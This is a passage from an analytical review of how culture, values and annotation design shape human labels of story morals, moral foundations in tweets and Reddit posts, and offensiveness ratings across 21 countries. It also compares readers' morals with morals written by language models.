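Such a filter can also remove people who honestly wrote a conventional lesson, which would make human morals look more varied and less like the models'. Wu and Piper repeated the comparisons between people and models with the rejected morals included, and the direction and significance of the results did not change. Machine-written answers that got past the filter are a problem for the comparison between countries, because a Swede and a Korean who both ask a chatbot for the moral will seem to have similar outlooks.

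### Does culture matter little, or does the design mute it?

The obvious interpretation is that culture matters little compared with individual variation. Culture could matter more than the results suggest, but only if the study's design increased the similarity between readers in different countries more than the similarity between readers in the same country.

Summaries could have this effect because they may leave out the parts of a novel that readers from different cultures interpret differently. In the English re-rating of story pairs, even the two sisters agreed more on morals when they read summaries. But in Wu and Piper's study, readers still drew different morals from the summaries. Readers of the same language reached a similarity of only about 0.43, and little of the variation followed language.

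The choice of readers is a stronger reason for doubt. People who take surveys on an international website may differ less across countries than their compatriots do, and Wu and Piper acknowledge that residence and fluency are imperfect signs of cultural background. Eight of the 14 novels, and the languages they were written in, come from Europe, so a small difference between Dutch and Swedish readers could offset a larger one between, say, Korean and Arabic-speaking readers. The appendix table gives some support for this. The variance between language pairs is about 0.001, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.03, about three times the average effect of sharing a language. That variation could be cultural, or the embedding models may handle some languages better than others.

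Having only three readers per story and language makes the estimate of a cultural difference less precise but does not bias it towards zero. The 14 stories together provide 588 same-language pairs. Each language has only 42 of these, enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 but not one of 0.01, so the data cannot support conclusions about particular countries.

Embeddings may well miss differences of value, because they respond strongly to topic and wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it, and the two versions still had a similarity of 0.96. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises similarity measures for reflecting topic and neglecting negation. If two readers disagree about whether a detective should reveal the truth, their morals could therefore get a high similarity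 score because both mention truth. The problem varies between models, though. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the two best set-ups scored a faithful paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90% of the time.

The same lesson can also be told in different ways. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four language models write stories from proverbs, either in the original or in translation. The stories mostly kept the same lesson but differed in which characters acted and held power. Alshaalan and colleagues warn that similarity scores alone can overstate how much cultural meaning survives.

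One of the embedding models, LaBSE, could instead exaggerate the effect of sharing a language. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, found that it separates English sentences from their Russian translations, so sentences may score as more similar because they are in the same language. LaBSE is also better at finding exact translations than at judging looser similarity. If it showed a same-language advantage of 0.033 and the other two models showed none, the average would be 0.011. Wu and Piper's regression adjusts for LaBSE's overall level but not for a larger same-language advantage, so separate results for each embedding model would help to check for this bias.

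The same study also surveyed new readers from the 14 backgrounds, without using embeddings. Each read one of five stories in their own language and chose the better of two morals. They strongly preferred morals written for that story, and slightly preferred morals by people from their own background. Every moral had first been translated through another language, so native phrasing was less likely to reveal the writer's background. The slight preference suggests that culture has some influence, but each type of comparison has only 210 choices, so a preference would need to reach about 57% to be clearly different from an even split.

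Even given these faults, readers in each country are unlikely to share a moral that outsiders miss, because readers in the same country disagree too much. But the 2% share for language and country comes from these readers and this measure, and may not hold for people in general. Culture may matter more for other labels, as it seems to for judgements of offence.

### Which values the morals express

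Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately code the morals using the ten values in Schwartz's theory of basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A moral could express several values or none. This coding comes closer to measuring the content of a lesson than embeddings do.

The two coders had very different thresholds. GPT-4o labelled 17% of the readers' morals with the value of security, while Gemini labelled 65%. These percentages therefore mean little by themselves, but each coder's labels can still be used to compare people with models. The table shows the share of each coder's labels that were security, self-direction, benevolence or universalism, the four most common values in the readers' morals.

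| Coder | Readers' morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini | 67% | 75% | 74% |

In both coders' labels, the language models' morals concentrate more on common values than the readers' morals do. Power and hedonism were rarer in the models' morals than in the readers'. Wu and Piper report that achievement was also rarer, but in Gemini's coding it was more common, appearing in 17% of the models' morals and 14% of the readers'.

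The models may also state values more explicitly, which would make those values easier for another model to detect. In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues found a similar imbalance in stories about pictures. People's stories were spread fairly evenly across the moral foundations, while language models overemphasised some.

These percentages combine readers from all 14 languages, so they don't show whether, say, Korean readers mention security more often than Italian readers. Comparing the languages this way would test for muted culture better than another similarity score would. Ideally, people who know each language would do the coding.

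### Morals written by language models

Wu and Piper had seven models write morals: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller open models (Gemma 3, Phi-3, Qwen3 and two sizes of Aya). They prompted each model to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the reader's country. GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals were more similar to readers' morals than the morals of readers in the same language were to each other. People in the survey consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

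A moral in the middle of many different answers is closer to each of them than they are to one another, so this result does not mean the models understood the stories better. If readers' vectors have an average similarity of 0.43, a vector at their centre would have a similarity of √0.43, or about 0.66, with each reader's vector. Wu and Piper also suggest that the models approximate such a centre. A general lesson may appeal to people choosing between two options even if few would have written it themselves.

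The models' morals varied much less across languages:

| Who wrote the morals | Average similarity across languages |
|---|---|
| Readers | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's 14 morals for the Dutch detective novel mention justice, as do half of Gemini's, but only one of the 14 human morals printed beside them does. Prompting in the reader's language made Gemini's morals vary more and GPT-4o's vary less, but both still varied less than people's. Morals from two of the smaller models varied more than people's, but they also matched readers' morals poorly, so the extra variety probably reflects low quality.

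Wu and Piper conclude that the models may lack cultural sensitivity, but their data show more clearly that the models lack the variety of individual readers. The human morals in different languages come from different people, and their morals would differ almost as much if they all spoke the same language. A model's 14 morals all come from one system. To test cultural sensitivity, researchers could collect several morals from a model for each story and language, and see whether morals in the same language are more alike than morals in different languages. For people, the difference was only 0.011, so a model could show no cultural difference and still be close to human readers in this respect.

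Opinion surveys provide more direct evidence of national differences. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's judgements changed with the language but did not reproduce the moral diversity between countries.

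### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the multilingual story-moral test on newer models, though researchers still use GPT-4o for this kind of work. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract morals from 12,924 English-language news articles from four regions. The two models' rankings of the most common moral keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. Morals extracted by models can show how North American and Indian articles differ, but not how people in those places would interpret them.

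Studies of related tasks suggest that newer models have not become more varied. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had models rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted. They subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length. The remaining agreement was 0.20 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, made by rival companies, and 0.04 between two readers. It was also higher between models from 2026 (0.18) than between models from 2024 (0.06), although the newer models in the sample were more often large. The models had instructions and the readers did not, which probably explains part of the gap between model and reader agreement.

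Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models resembled each other more than stories by people did, and that leading models especially converged on a generic average. Changing the prompt to discourage this, or making the models' word choices more random, made little difference. Neither study tested story morals, but both suggest that a newer model is unlikely to match the variety of the 588 human answers by default.

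## Moral concerns labelled in tweets and Reddit posts

Wu and Piper used language models to code the values in their readers' morals. In larger projects, people have labelled the moral concerns that tweets and Reddit comments appeal to. Raters of the main Twitter dataset agree more about care and fairness than about authority, loyalty and purity. The last three labels are also the rarest, which may explain some of the gap. There is little direct evidence that the raters' own values cause it.

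### Five moral foundations

Moral foundations theory divides people's moral concerns into five main groups, called foundations, each with a virtue and a vice. The examples below are invented and are all about a flood.

| Virtue and vice | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care and harm | Protecting others from suffering | "Please check on your elderly neighbours tonight" |
| Fairness and cheating | Justice, rights and equal treatment | "The rich streets got their power back first" |
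| Loyalty and betrayal | Standing by one's own group | "This town sticks together" |
| Authority and subversion | Respect for law, leaders and tradition | "Obey the evacuation order" |
| Purity and degradation | Keeping the body and sacred things from contamination | "Looters defiled our church" |

A text that condemns harm does not necessarily express care, so many datasets have separate labels for the virtue and the vice.

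### The Twitter corpus

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman et al., 2020) contains labels for 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy, the #MeToo movement, Black Lives Matter and the 2016 US presidential election. Few tweets express any given moral concern, so the researchers used a text-similarity method to find likely examples of each of the ten virtues and vices. How common a label is in the dataset therefore depends partly on this selection.

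The raters were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. The original paper reports 13 raters, but *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) counts 23 in the data. Most tweets have labels from three or four raters, who could each apply several labels or mark the tweet as non-moral.

The raters had repeated training sessions and a guide with key terms for each label, such as "solidarity" for loyalty and "duty" for authority. They were supposed to label consistently without taking shortcuts that raised agreement at the expense of their own judgement. This puts the dataset between the descriptive and prescriptive approaches that Röttger and colleagues distinguish.

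The guide explains that the task is hard because the moral concern in a text can depend on who wrote it. If a secular liberal writes that everything going on with abortion is "reprehensible", this could be a complaint about women's rights, and so about fairness. From a conservative Christian, the same words could be an objection to abortion itself, and so about purity. Raters usually know nothing about the writer, so the guide tells them to rely mainly on what the text says. But they can also read a text too literally, for example by labelling it as a concern about harm when someone says they will "murder" a dog because it is so cute.

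Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, give an example of a tweet that divided its raters. It calls on men to remind Donald Trump what respect and integrity mean, and adds that "Humility and compassion are necessary to serve as a leader." Two raters chose care and one chose fairness. No rater chose authority, which the guide associates with good leadership, although the words "respect" and "leader" could also suggest it.

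When raters disagree about a tweet, its gold label depends on how researchers combine their answers. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes a tweet that two raters labelled only as harm and a third labelled as care and fairness. Hoover and colleagues count a label if at least half the raters chose it, which leaves only harm. The Mformer paper merges each virtue with its vice, such as care with harm, and counts a foundation if at least one rater chose it, so the same tweet is labelled as both care and fairness.

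Counting half the raters as a majority also affects the gold labels when the number of raters is even. Most of the election tweets had four raters. For election tweets with an even number of raters, 61% of the gold labels had the support of exactly half the raters.

### Is agreement low because the labels are rare?

Ren and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each foundation across all 23 raters. Agreement was low to moderate on all five, and noticeably lower on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. Psychologists call these three the binding foundations because they concern the group rather than the individual. Fewer people endorse them strongly. Ren and colleagues conclude that they are more ambiguous than the other two.

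But these are also the three rarest labels. The table shows how often raters applied them, counting virtue and vice together, and two measures of agreement from Hoover and colleagues: a kappa for more than two raters, and the companion figure that Di Eugenio and Glass recommend, which ignores how common a label is. Both columns are simple averages over the seven topics and over virtue and vice. (The original paper's column for all topics merely repeats the figures for Hurricane Sandy.)

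| Foundation | Share of annotations | Kappa | Twice raw agreement, minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20.4% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 19.2% | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Authority | 14.4% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Purity | 9.3% | 0.20 | 0.86 |

Raters agree least on purity according to kappa, but most according to the other measure. Hoover and colleagues take the higher figures from the second measure as a sign that agreement is reasonably good, but that measure gives higher scores to rare labels. Neither measure can show whether purity is harder to recognise than care.

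A simple model shows how far rarity alone could lower alpha. Suppose that a share π of tweets really express a concern. Each rater independently labels a share *s* of those tweets and, by mistake, a share *f* of the others. The overall share of labels is then p = πs + (1 − π)f, and with many tweets:

α = π(1 − π)(s − f)² / (p(1 − p))

The next table applies this formula to the label shares above. Raters recognise all five foundations equally well in every row, and only the frequency of the concern changes from row to row.

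| Raters' accuracy | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 70% of tweets with the concern and 8% of others | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Label 55% of tweets with the concern and 2% of others | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

In the first row, rarity alone reduces alpha from 0.38 for care to 0.09 for purity, because most of the purity labels would be mistakes. In the second row, raters miss more concerns but falsely identify fewer, and rarity doesn't lower alpha. Rarity could therefore explain the whole gap or none of it, depending on how often raters see a concern that isn't there.

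A more direct check is to compare labels that were about equally common within one topic. Each frequency below is the share of tweets with that gold label.

| Topic | Label | Frequency | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 election | Care | 7% | 0.32 |
| 2016 election | Purity | 8% | 0.19 |
| #MeToo | Harm | 9% | 0.35 |
| #MeToo | Authority | 8% | 0.19 |
| Black Lives Matter | Care | 6% | 0.42 |
| Black Lives Matter | Authority | 5% | 0.54 |

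Raters agreed less on purity than on care in the election tweets, and less on authority than on harm in the #MeToo tweets. Rarity cannot explain either difference. But in the Black Lives Matter tweets, raters agreed more on authority than on care, and much more on loyalty (0.64) than on harm (0.39), although harm was twice as common. So the binding foundations are not always harder to label. Some topics may have standard phrases that make a concern obvious, such as expressions of solidarity in a protest movement.

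### Raters with no tweets in common

Differences between topics may also reflect differences between raters, because nobody labelled the whole corpus. Ren and colleagues drew a network linking raters who had labelled the same tweets, and concluded from its separate clusters that some groups of raters had no tweets in common. Their diagram leaves out links of fewer than 500 tweets, so these groups may share some, but the dataset offers little basis for comparing the groups.

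Suppose one group of raters applies the purity label to 5% of the tweets about a hurricane, and another group applies it to 15% of the tweets about sexual misconduct. The second group may apply the label more readily, or its tweets may express purity more strongly. We can't tell which from these labels, because if we assume that the raters are readier to apply the label and that their tweets express purity less strongly by the same amount, the predicted labels stay the same. Having each group label more tweets on its own topic would not change this, but a third rater who labelled tweets from both sets would help, because we could then compare each group with that rater.

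The separation also affects alpha, because its expected disagreement is based on the labels for all topics together. The gold label was degradation for 19% of the #MeToo tweets and 3% of those about All Lives Matter. If raters had applied the label at random at those rates, alpha would be zero within each topic but about 0.07 for the two topics combined, assuming equal numbers of tweets. Part of the agreement in a pooled figure may therefore reflect only that some topics involve a concern more often than others.

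If all 23 raters had labelled the same few hundred tweets from all seven topics, researchers could compare any two raters directly, which would solve most of this problem.

### Do raters see the concerns they hold themselves?

A rater who cares deeply about loyalty might notice appeals to loyalty that others miss. Hoover and colleagues thought such effects were likely, particularly for political tweets. They had 13 raters complete questionnaires on their politics and moral values. Ten were at least slightly liberal, one was moderate and two leaned conservative.

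On a scale from 0 to 5, the 13 raters' own concern averaged 3.67 for care, 3.55 for fairness, 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. Ranking the labels from most to least common in the dataset gives the same order. Two unrelated orders would match by chance once in 120 times.

The raters may have labelled care more often than purity because the tweets contain more appeals to care, rather than because the raters value it more. In *The Moralization Corpus*, where the raters had a background in linguistics and the texts were German, care and harm were also the most common labels, followed by fairness and cheating, while authority and subversion accounted for only 3% and 2%. The averages also don't show how individual raters' values relate to their labels. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each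 member. The raters as a group may value purity little and rarely label it, even if those who value it more do not label it more often.

The right test is whether raters who value a concern more than other raters also find it more often in the same tweets. Nobody seems to have reported this test for this corpus. Hoover and colleagues had not yet made full use of the questionnaires when they published the dataset, and Ren and colleagues could not obtain the answers. If the count of 23 raters is correct, ten have no published profile. With the other 13, a correlation between values and labels would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the narrow range of political views would make one harder to find.

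There is better evidence that individual raters have stable tendencies. Ren and colleagues used a model with a layer for each rater and found two raters of similar tweets who both favoured the harm label, but one applied the fairness label often and the other rarely. Different values or different understandings of "fairness" could produce this pattern, whereas a general habit of giving many or few labels would not.

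The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus is no better suited to the question. It contains about 16,000 comments and uses a later version of the theory, which splits fairness into equality (treating people alike) and proportionality (rewarding people in proportion to their contribution). Raters could also choose "thin morality" for a weak moral signal that fits no foundation. But Falk and Lapesa count only five raters and note that the data they used contain no information about these raters. Even with complete profiles, five people would be too few to separate the influence of values from that of politics, gender or personal habit.

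*That is Unacceptable* (2025) has a more suitable design. It recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers to label YouTube comments about controversies involving celebrities. Each of the 57 raters received 210 comments, and the final dataset has 11,935 labels for 2,094 comments, or nearly six per comment. The study recorded the raters' moral profiles and compared them with traits such as age and gender. There are enough raters to test whether values predict labels among people of the same age or occupation. However, the raters were interested in the subject and may hold stronger views than the general public.

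Raters' personalities could also affect their labels. Xu and Jurgens cite research that linked agreeableness and conscientiousness to more lenient ratings. Researchers who record only raters' moral values could mistake such leniency for an effect of those values.

### One or two raters per language

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of labelling to 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, about half of them hate speech. Native speakers chose up to three moral concerns per tweet, ranked them by importance and highlighted the words that supported each choice. The raters also gave details of their demographics and psychological traits.

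The highlighted words help explain disagreements. If two raters highlight the same phrase but choose different labels, they interpret it differently. If they highlight different phrases, one may have overlooked something. For the Portuguese tweets, the overlap between the two raters' highlights was 0.55 to 0.63, where 1 means they always marked the same words.

The dataset cannot show how moral labelling differs between cultures, because it has two raters for Portuguese and only one for each of the other languages. Tweets labelled as harm account for 41% of all words in the English part and 6% in the Portuguese part. The two parts differ in topic, language and raters, so this gap may not reflect a difference in moral outlook. The Portuguese tweets date from the resignation of Brazil's justice minister under President Jair Bolsonaro, while the English ones come from general collections of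 offensive and hateful tweets.

Giving all raters the same tweets in translation would remove the difference in topic, but there would still be too few raters. Suppose the rate at which people within one country use the loyalty label has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Two people from the same country would then differ by between 5 and 6 points on average. A study would need about 17 raters from each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between the countries. With one rater per country, it could not estimate how much people within a country vary. A detailed profile of that rater would not help, because any trait in it could equally be the cause of a difference.

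The Portuguese labels are another reason to doubt that the binding foundations are always harder to label. Kappa was above 0.80 for loyalty, subversion and degradation, and between 0.61 and 0.80 for the other seven virtues and vices, including care and harm. The political crisis may have made loyalty and subversion easy to recognise. These values are not comparable with those for the Twitter corpus, because the two raters discussed their disagreements before Trager and colleagues calculated the final scores.

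In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) chose two raters with different backgrounds to label 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, and surveyed the raters' politics, moral values, personality and cultural outlook. Kappa was 0.81 for the moral concern each rater considered most important, 0.67 for the second and 0.61 for the third. By contrast, Hoover and colleagues found that their raters agreed far less on which concern was dominant than on whether a concern was present.

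The Brazilian kappas are hard to interpret because Vargas and colleagues used weighted kappa, which is meant for rating scales, but moral foundations have no order. Numbering the labels differently could change the values.

Large moral datasets also exist in other languages. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 Chinese social media comments, each labelled by at least three trained raters. But comparing these labels with the Twitter labels would again fail to separate the effect of the raters' culture from that of the texts' content.

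### Predicting which texts will divide raters

Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement depends on the text even without information about the raters. Falk and Lapesa measured features of each text, such as length, readability, emotional tone and irony, and used them to predict how much its raters disagreed. The features explained 18% of the variation in disagreement for the Twitter corpus, 10% for the Reddit corpus and 3% for a set of about 9,000 arguments labelled with human values.

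Raters disagreed more when texts were more complex. Irony also increased disagreement in the tweets and Reddit comments, while personal stories reduced it. Names of people and places reduced disagreement on Twitter but increased it on Reddit. Falk and Lapesa suggest that a name often dominates a short tweet and makes its moral content easier to identify. They attribute the low figure for arguments partly to clearer texts and stricter guidelines.

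The unexplained 82% for tweets includes careless answers, unmeasured features and chance, as well as any influence of raters' values. If 30% of all possible raters would apply a label to a tweet, a random panel of three would be unanimous 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). One panel can therefore agree on a tweet that divides another, and no analysis of the tweet's wording could predict which panel would agree.

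In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to identify divisive arguments in the same collection. One argument favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in new ideas. One rater linked this to universalism, the value of concern for everyone, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. The researchers selected eight common values and the four raters who shared the most labelled arguments. An argument counted as divisive for a value if the four disagreed on whether the value applied.

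They compared two approaches. The first predicted each rater's labels and checked whether the predictions differed. The second predicted disagreement directly from the argument. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are divisive) with recall (the share of divisive cases that the model finds).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
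|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting each rater's labels | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Predicting disagreement directly | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Direct prediction worked much better, which makes sense. To infer a disagreement from four separate predictions, a model has to be right about the one rater who differs, and models tend to predict the common answer for everybody. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the two approaches may not have been tested on the same mix of cases. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced divisive and non-divisive cases only for the direct approach. A random guesser's precision equals the share of divisive cases in the test data, so about half of those cases were divisive. If the first approach had been tested on the same data, its precision of at most 0.40 would mean that the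 arguments it flagged were divisive less often than average, which would be odd.

Dataset makers could use a model of this kind to decide where to collect more labels. But it learns which arguments are divisive from the labels of four people with Western backgrounds. A more varied group could disagree about an argument that all four label alike, and the model would have no examples of that disagreement.

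## Offensive language judged by people in 21 countries

The Twitter corpus has too few raters with known values to show whether values affect labels. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive online comments were and then answer questions about their moral values. Average offensiveness scores differed between world regions, and raters who put more weight on preventing harm gave higher scores. Both effects were small compared with the differences between individuals.

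### One experiment, two papers

The team describes the dataset in a second paper, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). The first paper appeared in December 2023 and the second in April 2024. Both use the same raters and ratings, so agreement between them is not a replication. The *D3CODE* data release serves both papers.

The 4,554 comments are in English and come from two collections by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. About half are comments that Jigsaw's raters tended to disagree about. Another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The last 10% express moral sentiments, which the researchers identified with a model trained on the Twitter corpus.

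Each rater scored 40 comments on a five-point scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), or marked a comment as not understood. Five of the 40 were harmless test comments, such as a polite request to explain a point, and the researchers removed anyone who rated any of these offensive. The other 35 formed a set that at least three people from every region rated. This works out to about 33 ratings per comment, close to the 32.6 reported in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), which fits models to the data.

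The raters then responded to 36 statements from a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. Each person received separate scores from 1 to 5 for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

### Why offence involves a moral judgement

Two readers may agree on what a joke about a religious ritual says and whom it is about, but one finds it offensive because he believes sacred things deserve respect, while the other thinks religion is a fair target for jokes. To call the joke offensive, a reader needs a standard for how people should treat each other, which the words alone don't supply. Davani and colleagues therefore treat the rating as a moral judgement. They also point to disputes over content moderation, where people weigh protection from abuse against freedom of speech.

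Half the raters saw a note defining extremely offensive language as profanity or very rude language that uses hurtful words to insult a person or group. They still had to judge how hurtful a remark was and whether the writer meant it as an insult. Differences between regions were only a little smaller among raters who saw the note. The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that a short definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement.

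Still, raters may not always be making a moral judgement when they score offensiveness. One person might score how coarse the vocabulary is by local manners, and another might predict how the target would react without sharing the reaction. Davani and colleagues suggest that norms of language use could explain the unusually low scores from China. Researchers can use the questionnaire to test how much moral values contribute to the scores.

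### Differences between regions

| Region | Countries and number of raters | Average score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | UAE 234, Egypt 225, Qatar 57 | 1.19 |
| Latin America | Brazil 237, Mexico 163, Argentina 149 | 1.13 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | India 444, Singapore 110 | Between 0.80 and 1.13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Nigeria 366, Ghana 164 | Between 0.80 and 1.13 |
| North America | Canada 378, US 173 | Between 0.80 and 1.13 |
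| Western Europe | UK 305, Netherlands 138, Germany 109 | Between 0.80 and 1.13 |
| Oceania | New Zealand 333, Australia 184 | 0.80 |
| Sinosphere | Vietnam 221, China 176, Japan 100, South Korea 43 | 0.80 |

Raters in the first four regions were more likely to call comments offensive than raters in the last four. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian Cultural Sphere, Western Europe with North America, and the Sinosphere with Oceania.

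The regional differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, object that the earlier analysis controlled for these traits only one at a time. They reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings, including D3CODE, and grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, including a rater's cultural zone improved the prediction of ratings even after they controlled for the available demographic traits together. This makes it less likely that the regional differences only reflect who took part in each place.

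But the differences between countries and between regions are small. Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variation in scores to individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Within the four regions whose averages appear in the table, the standard deviation of the scores ranges from 1.19 to 1.48. If 1.3 is typical, the percentages imply that overall scoring levels have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across individuals, 0.2 across countries and 0.1 across regions.

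Raters' overall levels overlap a lot even between the Arab region and Oceania, which have the widest regional gap, at 0.39 points. If levels are roughly normally distributed, a random rater from the Arab region would have the higher level about 63% of the time. This is a clearer difference than the 52% for sharing a language in the story-moral study, though the two figures measure different things.

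The regional averages also hide differences between countries. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. The Sinosphere averaged 0.80, so its other three countries together must have averaged about 0.9 or more, higher than Oceania's average. Davani and colleagues repeated the regional analysis without China, and their main results held.

### Agreement within a region

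A region can have a high average score without its raters agreeing about which comments are offensive. The spread of scores doesn't show how much they agree either. It was larger in the Arab region (1.48) than in Oceania (1.19), but scores can't fall below 0, so they have less room to vary in a group whose average is close to 0. The spread also includes real differences between comments, which would raise agreement rather than lower it.

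Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variation. If countries differed only in their average ratings, comparing raters within one country would remove just that 3.6% from the disagreement. An alpha of 0.30 for raters worldwide would then rise to about 0.31 for raters from the same country.

That calculation leaves out differences over particular comments. Suppose raters in one country are offended by blasphemy but not by sexual jokes, and raters in another feel the opposite. Their average scores could be identical, which would make the country share zero even though they disagree about many comments. The 3.6% is therefore better read as a measure of how much countries and regions differ in general sensitivity. Culture could have a larger effect on which comments offend people.

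### Six clusters of moral values

*D3CODE* also groups raters by their values instead of by where they live, using a method called K-means. A rater's six questionnaire scores can be treated as a point in a space with six dimensions. The distance between a rater *x* and the centre *c* of a cluster is:

d(x, c) = √((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (x₆ − c₆)²)

To form six clusters, the method starts with six provisional centres and assigns each rater to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the raters assigned to it, reassigns everybody, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. People in the same cluster end up with similar scores on all six values, wherever they live. (The published version of the paper calls the method "K-nearest neighbors", which is probably a slip. That method classifies new cases by comparing them with cases that already have labels, so it can't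 create the groups.)

The clusters could still turn out to be regions under another name if people in each region shared the same values. The companion study tested how much each value varied between regions. With eight regions, the F statistic and its degrees of freedom give the share of variation that lies between them:

share = 7F / (7F + 4287)

| Moral value | F | Share of variation between regions |
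|---|---|---|
| Purity | 203.55 | 25% |
| Loyalty | 158.30 | 21% |
| Authority | 102.25 | 14% |
| Proportionality | 51.24 | 8% |
| Care | 34.48 | 5% |
| Equality | 13.37 | 2% |

Regions differ most on purity, loyalty and authority, the three binding foundations, so a cluster of people who score high on these values will draw more heavily on some regions than on others. But at least three quarters of the variation in every value lies within regions. Grouping raters by region would leave all of that variation inside the clusters, and K-means would find a better division. Each region's raters must therefore be spread over several clusters, and a Nigerian and a Canadian with similar values can belong to the same one.

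### Care, purity and offence

Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether values explain why offence scores differ between regions. This method checks whether region predicts a value, whether the value predicts offence scores, and how much of the link between region and offence scores the value accounts for. Of the six values, each tested separately, care and purity had significant mediating effects.

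They then split each rater's care score into the country's average and the rater's deviation from it. People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average gave offence scores 0.14 points higher. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more than national norms, and in their abstract they describe moral values as far more important than geo-cultural distinctions.

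The coefficients don't support either claim well. The estimated effect of a country's average care score is 0.27, nearly twice the estimated effect of an individual's own score. The country estimate is not statistically significant (p = .087), but it is based on only 21 countries, while the individual estimate is based on thousands of people. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.58, so the country effect could be zero or several times the individual one. For purity, both estimates are 0.05, and only the individual one is significant because it was measured more precisely.

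The 39.5% of variation between individuals includes every lasting difference between raters, such as temperament, experience of abuse and response style, as well as moral values. Suppose that care scores within a country have a standard deviation of one point, a generous assumption for a scale from 1 to 5 on which most people score high. With an effect of 0.14 per point, care would account for about 3% of the differences between individuals and about 1% of all variation in the offensiveness scores. That is less than the 3.6% for country and region, and purity would add very little.

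Care can't explain most of the regional gap either. A one-point difference in care goes with a 0.14-point difference in offence scores, so average care scores in the Arab region and Oceania would have to differ by 2.8 points to produce the 0.39-point gap between them. With the larger country-level estimate, they would still have to differ by 1.4 points. Neither difference is plausible, because only 5% of the variation in care is between regions. Purity varies much more between regions, but its effect on offence scores is about a third of care's. Values may therefore explain some of the regional gap, but most of it needs another explanation.

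The same figures suggest that if two of the six clusters differed by two points on care, their average offence scores would differ by about 0.28 points, less than the gap between the most distant regions. Moral values on this questionnaire are therefore probably no better than region at predicting how severely someone will score comments in general. They might be better at predicting which particular comments a person will object to, so a fair comparison would test that. If values matter more than region, raters in the same cluster but different regions should agree more about individual comments than raters in the same region but different clusters.

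The link with care also varies by region. Higher care and purity scores went with higher offence scores most strongly in the Arab region, but with lower offence scores in the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the data from China. When they excluded China, the mediating effects of care and purity became somewhat stronger.

### Which comments divide regions

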